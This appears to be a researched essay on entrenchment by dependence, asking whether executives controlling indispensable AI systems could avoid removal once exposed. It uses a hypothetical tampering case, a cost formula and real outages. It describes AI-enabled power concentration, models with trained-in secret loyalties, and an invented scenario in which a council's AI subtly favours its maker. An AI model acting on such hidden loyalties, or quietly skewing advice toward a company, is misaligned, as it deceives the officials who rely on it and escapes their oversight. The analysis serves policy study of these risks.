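# Can a group that controls indispensable AI systems be removed once it is exposed?

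## What would it mean for dependence on AI to make a group irremovable?

Banks, government departments and armed forces buy AI models from a small number of companies and have begun to build everyday work around these models. This reliance could eventually keep the people in charge of a supplier in their positions even after serious wrongdoing came to light, because removing them would do too much harm to everyone else. A short name for this is entrenchment by dependence.

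In a hypothetical country, one company's AI models check and release payments between banks, decide claims for unemployment and disability benefits, and plan the movement of fuel and spare parts for the army. An auditor finds that the chief executive and four other executives have tampered with the models. Payments to an opposition party's donors arrived late, claims from certain districts were rejected without a lawful reason, and army units whose commanders the executives distrusted went short of parts. The logs clearly show the tampering, and two of the company's engineers have testified. The police could arrest all five executives that afternoon, but no official can tell the finance minister what would happen to Friday's benefit payments if they did.

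The five executives are the controlling group, the people who decide what the supplier's systems do, how they change and whom they serve. The models are embedded AI systems because other organisations' essential work stops when the models stop. Exposure occurs when the auditor's finding gives the authorities adequate evidence. Removal means ending the executives' control, whether or not the systems keep running afterwards.

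### The argument in steps

1. Essential work comes to rely on a supplier's AI systems, so that stopping the systems would stop the work.
2. A few people control those systems.
3. Exposure comes only after the reliance has set in.
4. The authorities believe that if they remove the people, they will lose the systems.
5. They judge that loss to be worse than leaving the people in place, so they hold back.

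The argument that so few people would control these systems comes largely from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a state. As training costs rise, fewer companies can afford to develop the most advanced models. A chief executive at one of these companies could demand unrestricted access to the strongest models and direct computing power to favoured projects. If AI systems also take over the research, executives may no longer need most of the employees who might have objected.

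Dependence also makes a group irremovable only if exposure comes late. Suppose the auditor had found the tampering in the first year, while the benefits agency still employed people who could decide claims by hand. Dropping the supplier would have meant a backlog and some bad months. The agency still had a fallback at that point, meaning another system, supplier or manual procedure that can take over essential work. The point of no return, after which exposure no longer leads to removal, therefore depends on how quickly fallbacks disappear as well as how quickly the models spread.

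Dependence on AI protects a group mainly through what the authorities believe would happen if they lost its systems. They could be wrong, and the group could have encouraged the mistake. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the risk from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an invented scenario in which a US president proposes to block a merger that would create a company with 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A council's economic models predict collapse and China overtaking the US, and the proposal is quietly dropped. But the council runs its AI on the architecture of Apex, one of the merging companies, and its systems have been subtly favouring Apex all along. Nobody in the scenario ever catches Apex, and blocking a merger is far milder than removing anyone. Still, the scenario shows one way in which a company's own technology could lead officials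 to overestimate the harm of acting against it.

### What the group controls

Control of an AI supplier has several parts, and a government could take over some of them without the others.

The central part of an AI system is its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. They are stored as files, so anyone with a complete copy and suitable hardware can run the model. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to guard weights against theft. Because weights can be copied, a court-appointed administrator could in principle take them over too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also counts the databases a system draws on and particular kinds of prompts as part of the system, because these strongly affect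 what it can do. An administrator who obtained the weights but not the prompts containing the benefit rules would have a capable model with no instructions for the job.

The model also needs data centres full of specialised chips. This is true even of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. A footnote in *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that is separate from the 80,000 Hours profile, points out that running AI at scale still depends on a few chipmakers and cloud companies. A controlling group that rents its data centres is in a weaker position than one that owns them, because a government can deal directly with their owner.

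The group can keep influencing the system through updates. The supplier sends out new versions to correct faults and close security holes, and it can use the same channel to change what the model does. The five executives could have done their tampering this way. The group may also hold access credentials, the passwords and cryptographic keys that let someone install a version, read the logs or switch the service off. The authorities can easily cancel the credentials they know about, but if they miss one, the group may still have a way in.

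The service also depends on expert staff to keep it running from day to day. A court can order a company to hand over files and keys, but it cannot make several hundred engineers work well for new management. But the executives cannot count on those engineers to leave with them either, and two of the engineers have already testified.

How much any of this matters on the day of the arrests depends on where the model runs.

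| Where the model runs | Who holds the machines and weights | What the group can do from outside | What is left if the group goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier's own servers | The supplier holds both, and customers send requests over the internet | Stop the service or change the model at any moment | Nothing, unless someone takes over the servers and keeps them going |
| The customer's cloud | A cloud company owns the machines and stores the weights; the customer can use the model but usually cannot copy it | End the licence and withhold new versions | A working copy, for as long as the cloud company runs it |
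| An isolated network | The customer holds the machines and a copy of the weights, with no outside connection | Withhold new versions and technical help | A working copy that slowly goes out of date |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that taking part in society might come to require AI systems locked behind APIs that a handful of corporations control. An API is an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the supplier's servers and receives answers. Military secrecy instead favours networks that outsiders cannot reach. According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic's Claude was the first major AI model on classified military networks.

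Suppose the invented country's payments run on the supplier's servers, its benefits system in a government cloud account and its army logistics on an isolated network. The arrests would put payments at risk within hours. Benefits would probably continue until a licence dispute interrupted them, and the army could keep planning its fuel deliveries for months. But the army's model would still contain whatever was in it when it was delivered, including any secret loyalty (a hidden disposition, trained into the model, to serve a particular person or group).

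### Fear of disruption and threats of disruption

Dependence could protect the group passively or actively. The protection is passive if officials hold back because they fear what would follow an arrest, without the executives saying anything. It becomes active once the executives make the danger explicit. They might threaten to stop supplying the service (a withdrawal threat) or to make the systems fail or do damage (a sabotage threat).

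In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that as a government comes to depend on private companies, those companies gain power "whether or not they choose to exercise that power". He describes a telephone call about Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, during the war in Ukraine. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, thanked Musk for his help, acknowledged what it had cost him and pleaded for a few weeks to work out a contract. The Pentagon wanted to be sure that Musk could not suddenly stop providing the service. A department with an enormous budget was deferring to one man because it could not quickly replace what he supplied. But no one had exposed Musk for anything, and no one was trying to remove him. The call is evidence of how officials bargain with a supplier they need, but not of how they would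 treat one they had caught tampering.

Stix and colleagues apply similar reasoning to advanced AI. They distinguish a deliberate coup from an "unintentional power seizure", in which governments grow dependent on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. Chokepoints then form around the systems, and political power passes to the companies or individuals who control them. Companies might advise governments using exceptionally capable internal models, for example, until decisions in practice moved out of democratic institutions without anyone having planned it. *Infrastructural Capture*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, describes a comparable loop for large technology companies in general, in which agencies outsource difficult functions, outsourcing creates dependencies, and dependencies create political leverage. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can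 Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, argue that dependence on private AI moves policymaking out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts. All three sources describe how a supplier gains influence while it is in good standing. Stix and colleagues' account does not extend to what happens once misconduct is discovered.

The closest statement of the active form is a sentence in Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which says that an actor who controls indispensable AI infrastructure may use the position to "dictate terms" and "resist governance". Resisting governance could well include resisting removal.

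Passive protection and threats fail in different ways. Passive protection needs no cooperation from the group and could last while the executives were in custody, but it ends once officials learn that the systems would run without the executives. A threat can work even if the systems would otherwise have kept running, because the executives are threatening to cause the harm themselves. However, the threat has to be believable, and prosecutors can charge it as a further offence.

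### Needing AI, needing the supplier, needing the people

Discussions of dependence often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

- **Society cannot do without AI.** The test is the shutdown cost, the loss if the systems stop and nothing takes their place.
- **Society cannot do without this supplier.** Here the test is the replacement cost, which is the cost of moving to another supplier or operator, including losses during the move.
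- **Society cannot do without these people.** This turns on separability, the extent to which the systems can go on working under other people.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known case that shutting down AI systems will become very damaging. In their account, dependence grows without a coup, through decisions that each look sensible. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that accept it. AI-managed operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, so firms hand over whole departments and supply chains, and people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that eventually no one can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Similarly, no government dares to remove AI from its armed forces, because a modern force without it would be outmatched.

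This supports the claim that society would need AI, but not that it would need a particular company or the people who run it. The authors themselves conclude that effective control ends up with the AI systems. They compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison is a good one, but it does little to show that a controlling group would be irremovable, because a country that cannot live without its grid can still dismiss the directors of the grid company. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also point out that delegating work to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights and options for replacement.

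It is less clear whether society would need one particular supplier. Programmable Mutter describes contractors who become effectively irreplaceable because their knowledge is so specialized and their systems are so deeply embedded in government. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* treats ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, with the leading companies only months apart. The main risk it discusses, though, is that very fast progress would leave the police and army reliant on one company. Interchangeable models make a supplier easier to replace, but the benefits agency would still have to rebuild its prompts, connections and checks around another company's model.

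An argument that a supplier is hard to replace is easily mistaken for an argument that the people who run it are hard to remove. A writer in UnHerd predicts that whichever company comes to dominate the American government's AI will be "an almost unsackable monopolist", and asks how anyone gets rid of a system that all the operatives use every day. That difficulty is a reason to keep the system, but the government could dismiss the company's directors while the operatives went on using the same software.

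The five executives are actually safe from removal only if separability is low. It could be low because they alone hold some of the keys, because the engineers would leave with them, or because they have hidden something in the models that no one else can find. Otherwise, society could badly need AI, and this supplier in particular, and still lose little by removing them. A mistaken belief that separability is low would protect them just as well for a time. A minister told that stopping the systems would be a catastrophe may conclude that arresting the executives would be one too.

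### How much of this is in print

Little published work argues specifically that a group would survive exposure because others depend on its AI. Forethought concentrates on how a small group could seize power. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* describes how automation could shift economic, military, ideological and political power, but it does not discuss what happens to a group after it is discovered. Few people work on these questions. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and the LessWrong post puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. *New 80k problem profile*, a post by the 80,000 Hours profile's own author, calls the profile one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. The gap may therefore reflect how few people have looked, so it is weak evidence that the argument fails. Better evidence comes from banks,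 utilities and military suppliers, where governments have already had to deal with the managers of services that had to keep running.

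## When would a government leave an exposed group in place?

If the police arrest the five executives, the country may lose some of what their company supplies. If nobody arrests them, they can go on tampering. A government that simply compared the two losses would remove the group whenever

**c × d + q × D < L**

The letters stand for five quantities:

- **c** is the loss on each day of replacement, while the government moves to another supplier or operator.
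- **d** is the number of days that replacement takes.
- **q** is the chance that removing the group leads to sabotage.
- **D** is the damage that the sabotage would do.
- **L** is the expected loss from leaving the group in control.

The first product, c × d, is the replacement cost. The second, q × D, is the expected damage from sabotage.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Suppose each day of replacement costs $2bn, there is a one in ten chance of sabotage that would do $500bn of damage, and officials estimate that leaving the executives in control would lose $200bn. The expected damage from sabotage is then $50bn, however long replacement takes.

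If a rival supplier can take over in 10 days, disruption adds $20bn to the cost of removing the executives. The total is $70bn, and removal clearly pays. If the rival needs 120 days, disruption adds $240bn, the total rises to $290bn, and the government does better by leaving the executives in place, even though they have done exactly the same things. The break-even point is 75 days.

In this example, the point of no return is the break-even point, where removing the group costs as much as leaving it in place. If the benefits agency lets its last manual claims staff go and replacing the AI systems then takes 90 days instead of 60, the cost of removal rises from $170bn to $230bn, which is more than the cost of leaving the group in place.

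Other changes to the example matter just as much.

| Situation | Cost of removal | Loss from leaving the group | Does removal pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival ready in 10 days | $70bn | $200bn | Yes |
| Rival ready in 120 days | $290bn | $200bn | No |
| 120 days, no risk of sabotage | $240bn | $200bn | No |
| 120 days, but an administrator keeps the systems running, so the daily loss is only $0.1bn | $62bn | $200bn | Yes |
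| 120 days, and the group would do twice the harm | $290bn | $400bn | Yes |
| 10 days, but a one in two chance of sabotage | $270bn | $200bn | No |

The administrator's row shows how much separability is worth. A rival is no closer, but the cost of removal falls from $290bn to $62bn.

### What changes the terms

Replacing an AI system can be slow even if another company sells a good model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier's products. Competing models may also run on the same cloud or the same company's chips. If the executives' company owned the data centres that its rival rented, the rival would be a poor fallback.

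Researchers disagree about how far this applies to AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that firms can switch AI infrastructure more cheaply than older business software, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the code a firm has written stays portable. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of competition between AI companies, assumes that many business customers depend on one provider even when the market has several. But it notes that firms increasingly put a routing layer between their software and the models, which makes it easier to change provider. The portable-code argument fits a company that uses AI to write its own programs better than it fits the benefits agency, which would have to check that a new model decided claims lawfully before using it.

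The daily loss is unlikely to stay constant. It may grow, since a payment that arrives a day late is a nuisance but three weeks of missing payments could bankrupt a business. It may also shrink as people find workarounds and the government moves the most urgent work first. Multiplying c by d therefore gives only a rough estimate of the total loss.

Officials should count only the extra risk of sabotage that removal creates, because executives who stay in control can also do damage. If the chance of sabotage were 4% with them in place and 10% after their arrest, removal would add six percentage points, and the sabotage term would fall from $50bn to $30bn. Backups and isolated networks reduce the damage sabotage could do, however likely the group is to carry out its threat.

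The government can also wait and prepare. Suppose that six months of quiet work would cut replacement time from 120 days to 40, and that the $200bn loss from leaving the group in control builds up evenly over ten years. Waiting would cost $10bn and the later removal $130bn, for a total of $140bn, which is less than the cost of doing nothing. A government that makes no arrests now may therefore be preparing to make them later. However, the executives might notice and use the six months to make themselves harder to replace.

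### Why buyers end up in this position

Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other side then demands better terms. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), describes how competition among many bidders can turn into dependence between two parties once the contract is running. Some of the dependence develops only later, as staff learn by doing the work. The benefits agency may have chosen from six good offers and still have no practical alternative three years later.

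*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. A printer installs a press and leases its services to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The only other publisher who could use the press on that site would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down almost to $3,500, taking up to $2,000 a day from the printer, who has no better offer.

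The printer may have power too. If the publisher cannot quickly find another press, the printer can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues say that a threat to pull out the press is credible "even though illegal", because even a short interruption would cost a newspaper a great deal. They observe that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, and suggest that one reason is that a book can wait. Benefit payments due on Friday are more like a newspaper, because they cannot wait.

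A supplier can have this power without a monopoly. Klein and colleagues stress that the power comes from the cost of switching suppliers later, even when many companies could have supplied the asset at the start.

Owning the equipment solves only part of the problem. The owner of a printing press can dismiss an employee who neglects it, but Klein and colleagues note that an employee with special knowledge of how to maintain it could still cheat the owner. A government that took over the supplier's servers would have the same problem with the supplier's engineers.

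*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies the economics of switching costs to AI suppliers and describes a problem similar to exposure without removal. In its model, customers may monitor a supplier, but high switching costs make it harder for them to act on the faults they find, so the supplier has less reason to fix them. The model covers ordinary commercial customers, who can complain or leave, while a government can also prosecute.

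Williamson's test for judging existing arrangements closely resembles the formula. He presumes that an arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after subtracting the cost of switching. But critics can rebut this presumption if the obstacles to change are unfair, such as predatory behaviour. This exception matters if the executives deliberately made themselves hard to replace, because a government that kept them on account of their booby traps would be rewarding them for setting the traps.

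### From interrupted trade to political influence

Hold-up theory is mostly about money, but Albert Hirschman made a political version of the argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In his account, a large country steers its trade so that an interruption would hurt its smaller partners much more than itself. It may never need to interrupt the trade, because the smaller countries know that it could and adjust their policies to keep it going. Hirschman called this the influence effect.

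*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, extends the idea to the inputs needed for AI and argues that durable economic power tends to entrench itself. It draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who holds that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power. However, the IMF (2026) describes an input as a choke point only if the country controlling it has a dominant share and buyers would also struggle to find alternatives.

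Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formally model this reasoning in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A dominant country threatens to cut others off from something they need, such as its payment system, unless they make concessions. The targets can comply and keep access, or refuse and manage without it. They will refuse any demand that would harm them more than losing access would. The inequality for removal follows the same logic. The group demands to be left in control, and the government loses L if it complies and c × d + q × D if it refuses.

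The dominant country can increase its power by making refusal more painful or by making its service cheaper or better. An AI supplier could likewise gain power over a government just by selling an excellent product at a low price.

Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises disproportionately as control approaches 100%. Controlling 95% of an input gives much more power than controlling 85%, because freeing up that 10% can give a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. For the invented country, this suggests that giving a second supplier a modest share of benefit claims could reduce the first supplier's power by much more than the share implies. The comparison is loose, though, because the second supplier would need enough spare computing power to take on the rest of the claims quickly.

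These theories of trade leave out an option that a government has against a company on its own territory. The finance minister's government might be able to arrest the executives and keep their servers running, whereas a small country cannot arrest a large country's leaders and keep trading with it. The better other people can run the systems, the more the trade analogy exaggerates the executives' power.

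### Why officials may delay even when removal pays

Britain gave in to a threat of this general kind in 2006, as the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) describes. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating allegations that the arms company BAE Systems had paid bribes over military aircraft contracts with Saudi Arabia, and in July it was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. Saudi representatives then told the prime minister's chief of staff that unless the investigation stopped, Saudi Arabia would not buy Typhoon fighters and would end its close intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The SFO's director ended it that December. The court took its account of the threat from the campaigners who brought the case, since the government had not specifically admitted it.

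The High Court ruled in April 2008 that the director had acted unlawfully, but the House of Lords reversed the ruling in July. New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008) summarises the Lords' decision as finding that he was entitled to conclude that protecting British lives outweighed pursuing the investigation. The law lords still called the threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome", according to *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008), a press release from the losing side, The Corner House.

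This case shows how officials weigh an immediate danger against a slower harm, and officials dealing with an AI supplier would face several of the same pressures. But it was not a removal, the threat came from a foreign state, and the investigators were still gathering evidence.

**Blame.** The British ambassador told the director that "British lives on British streets were at risk". No one could point to a similarly immediate harm from dropping a bribery case. A minister who arrests the executives will likewise have to answer for any outage that week, whereas the damage from leaving them in place may appear after she has left office. If she counts only a quarter of the $200bn, or $50bn, even a removal that takes 10 days and costs $70bn looks like a mistake. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a model of coercion through trade, treats political pressure from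 shortages as one of the factors that determine each side's bargaining power.

The executives might also pressure the banks before approaching the minister. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* that private firms give less weight than their government does to the wider consequences of giving in. Each bank would want its payments to clear and could leave others to defend self-government. In 2005, months before the Saudi threat, BAE asked for the investigation to end, partly because it feared losing a very large export contract.

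**Disputed evidence.** The formula applies to a group known to be guilty. If officials are unsure, they should multiply L by the probability that the accusation is true. In the 10-day case, removal is worthwhile once they are more than 35% confident. If replacement takes 60 days, they need to be more than 85% confident. Dependence can therefore raise the standard of proof in practice without any change in the law. The executives could also blame every late payment on a software fault, much as the printer might allege a breakdown. Klein and colleagues note that such opportunism is hard to prove in court.

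Removing the executives might require several authorities to agree, such as prosecutors, the finance ministry, the army and a court. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, there would be only a 41% chance that all four agreed. In the BAE case, a single decision was enough to end the investigation, even though officials had refused several times to stop it. The attorney general and the SFO's director resisted pressure from ministers in January 2006, and the attorney general was still resisting in October. The SFO's assistant director pointed out that the government was repeating the previous year's arguments and that the consequences it feared had not happened. The director then met the ambassador three times, and the prime minister wrote personally to the attorney general.

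**The value of self-government.** The $200bn in the example is its least certain number. Economists can try to estimate the cost of late payments, but it is much harder to estimate what a country loses when five people can quietly deprive an opposition party of money. The SFO official in charge of the BAE case advised that it was impossible for the director to weigh such considerations against each other.

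One response is to forbid officials from weighing some of them. Under Article 5 of the OECD's convention on bribing foreign officials, national economic interest and relations with other states must not influence an investigation. For an AI supplier, a rule like this would remove much of c × d from the calculation. But Article 5 did not save the BAE investigation. In his letter, the prime minister acknowledged the article and based his request on national security. A supplier whose models plan the army's fuel deliveries could make the same argument.

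Giving in once may make a second demand more likely, so L, the cost of leaving the executives in place, should include that risk. Suppose leaving them in place creates a 50% chance that they later demand something else worth $200bn. That adds $100bn to L, bringing it to $300bn, and removing them then costs less than leaving them in place, even if replacement takes 120 days. A minister who considers only the first demand will underestimate L, especially if that demand sounds modest, such as dropping one prosecution.

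Political pressure can also push towards removal. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* reasonably assumes that a defending country has a bargaining advantage if it has a strong norm of resisting coercion. Voters who have read the auditor's report might insist on arrests regardless of the finance ministry's figures, and leaving the executives in place could then be the greater risk to a minister's career.

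## How costly is it to lose an AI supplier today?

In the invented country, replacement takes between 10 and 120 days and costs $2bn a day. Real figures are much harder to find. Surveys count the organisations that use AI and the companies they buy it from, but better evidence on losses comes from times when a supplier's models or other widely used software suddenly stopped working.

### How many organisations use AI

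Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share had risen to 24.6% by the survey that ended on 4 October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the bureau's data. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates a share of 40.7% from the October data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and in November 2025 began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

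Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, but its data apparently come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not a representative sample of all firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI, but the survey covered only 2,473 alumni of the bank's training programme.

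None of these figures measures whether work would stop without AI. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service, but both count as users. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the firms using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

A US Chamber of Commerce survey comes closer to measuring dependence. Among small businesses using AI, 78% expected limits on access to slow their growth and 75% expected them to hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. But the Chamber lobbies for business, and a firm that would grow more slowly without AI could still operate the day after losing it.

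Counts of government AI use also don't show how important each use is. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI for 2024, about twice as many as the year before. Uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Each use adds one to the total, whether the system decides benefit claims or summarises meetings. A group seeking protection from removal would gain far more from running one system that decides benefit claims than from running a hundred that summarise meetings.

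### How many companies supply it

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (December 2025) that Anthropic accounts for 40% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, OpenAI for 27% and Google for 21%. The combined figure of 88% is widely repeated. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

OpenRouter is a gateway through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a more recent blog post based on its traffic, puts the same three companies' combined share at only 29% in the last week of June 2026. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi had 37%. Menlo surveyed companies about their spending, while OpenRouter counts the text that developers send, and developers send a lot of text to cheap models. OpenRouter's figures also exclude large organisations that buy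 directly from a supplier. For a bank or a benefits agency, Menlo's estimate is probably the better guide, though it is now almost a year old.

Many customers use more than one model. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, though some of those models will have come from the same company. Moving work between companies seems to be less common. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, 11% of respondents had switched supplier during the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. An account with a second supplier is a useful fallback only if the customer has already tried the same work on that supplier's models.

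### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

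The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. The government's letter has not been published. Tech Policy Press mentions an account, based on a single source, that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

Americans lost access along with everyone else. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, they included the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos. British MP Al Carns claimed that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses that used the models in production were interrupted in the middle of tasks and usually had no contractual remedy. Customers who bought access through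 Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and so applied on every cloud platform.

Access came back in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, less than 19 days after the order. Customers of the big cloud companies waited somewhat longer. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter that passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 now handled fewer coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

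**What users did.** On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last week of June. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and its share rose from nothing to 6.7%. Some developers moved very quickly. Daily traffic to Z.ai's previous model jumped from about 63 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to 345 billion on 17 June, then collapsed as traffic shifted to GLM-5.2.

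The order and the new model arrived together, so the traffic figures don't show how many people needed a replacement and how many were curious about a cheap new product. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the week of the release and the end of June, and it was still higher than in the week before Fable 5 existed. Many users probably went back to an older Claude model. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes an analyst who called the shift to GLM-5.2 "partial routing, not overnight replacement".

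Fable 5 was three days old when customers lost it, and Anthropic's previous models still worked. The research firm Forrester judged the direct losses to be limited because companies had barely begun to integrate Fable 5. A customer who lost all of Anthropic's models after two years of building around them could be much worse off, so the small shifts in June are weak evidence that losing a whole supplier would do little damage.

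They are better evidence about the authorities. Officials took a leading company's best models away from its customers, including one of their own intelligence agencies, without arranging a substitute. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening. But the government was not trying to remove anyone, and it acted before customers could come to depend much on the models.

### Shorter and larger interruptions

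Ordinary outages are more common than government orders. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examines failure records for eight services. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed less often than Anthropic's Claude, but its failures took longer to fix. A fault at OpenAI was also less likely to spread from one of its services to another. This matters to customers whose fallback is a different product from the same company.

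Italy had a longer interruption. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. Their first paper covered more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub and found that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so part of the recovery came from people evading the ban.

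Their later paper, which covers more than 36,000 users, complicates this result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both papers describe individuals using a chatbot in 2023, when few organisations relied on one for essential work.

Failures of more deeply embedded software have cost far more. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and full recovery took more than a week. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4bn for the largest 500 American companies, not counting Microsoft. Much of the disruption came in the first few days, so the invented figure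 of $2bn a day is at least plausible for software this widespread.

Amazon's cloud business, which hosts thousands of websites and apps, had a serious failure on 20 October 2025 that lasted about 15 hours. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, put the insured losses at between $38m and $581m. This is much less than CrowdStrike's failure cost, perhaps partly because Amazon could restore the service centrally, whereas the CrowdStrike update had disabled customers' own machines. Losing access to an AI service would usually resemble the Amazon case, though a supplier that sent out a damaging update could cause a failure more like CrowdStrike's.

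Most customers waited out both failures because they expected the service back within hours or days, so neither failure shows the full cost of replacing a supplier. If the police arrested the five executives and the models stopped, nobody could promise the benefits agency that the service would return.

### How good the substitutes are

If only one supplier stops, its customers can switch to the others, so the loss depends on how closely those rivals match it. Shutdown cost would be a better measure of the loss only if every supplier stopped, or if the others lacked the capacity to take new customers.

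In the June episode, Anthropic unusually tried to show that its own model was not special. It gave the tasks in Amazon's report to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight reproduced the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. But the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had a strong reason to emphasise this result because it wanted the order lifted.

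Customers could also switch to open-weight models, which remain usable even if their developers go out of business. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That lag matters little for work that AI was already doing well last winter. If the benefits agency was satisfied with its supplier's model in January, an open-weight model of similar quality should have been available by about May.

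The gap is wider for some tasks. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that month. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running its own code through a browser vulnerability, the most serious outcome (41 tasks) | None | About 20 tasks |
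| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get quite this performance. Even so, an organisation that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own defences would lose some capability by moving to an open-weight model. But much everyday security work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need the strongest model.

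A model's low price can also understate the cost of using it. *Quantitative Analysis* gives GLM-5.2's price as a tenth of Fable 5's, but GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. Kimi K3's weights are free, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even heavily compressed weights would take up more than a terabyte, several times the memory of a leading AI chip.

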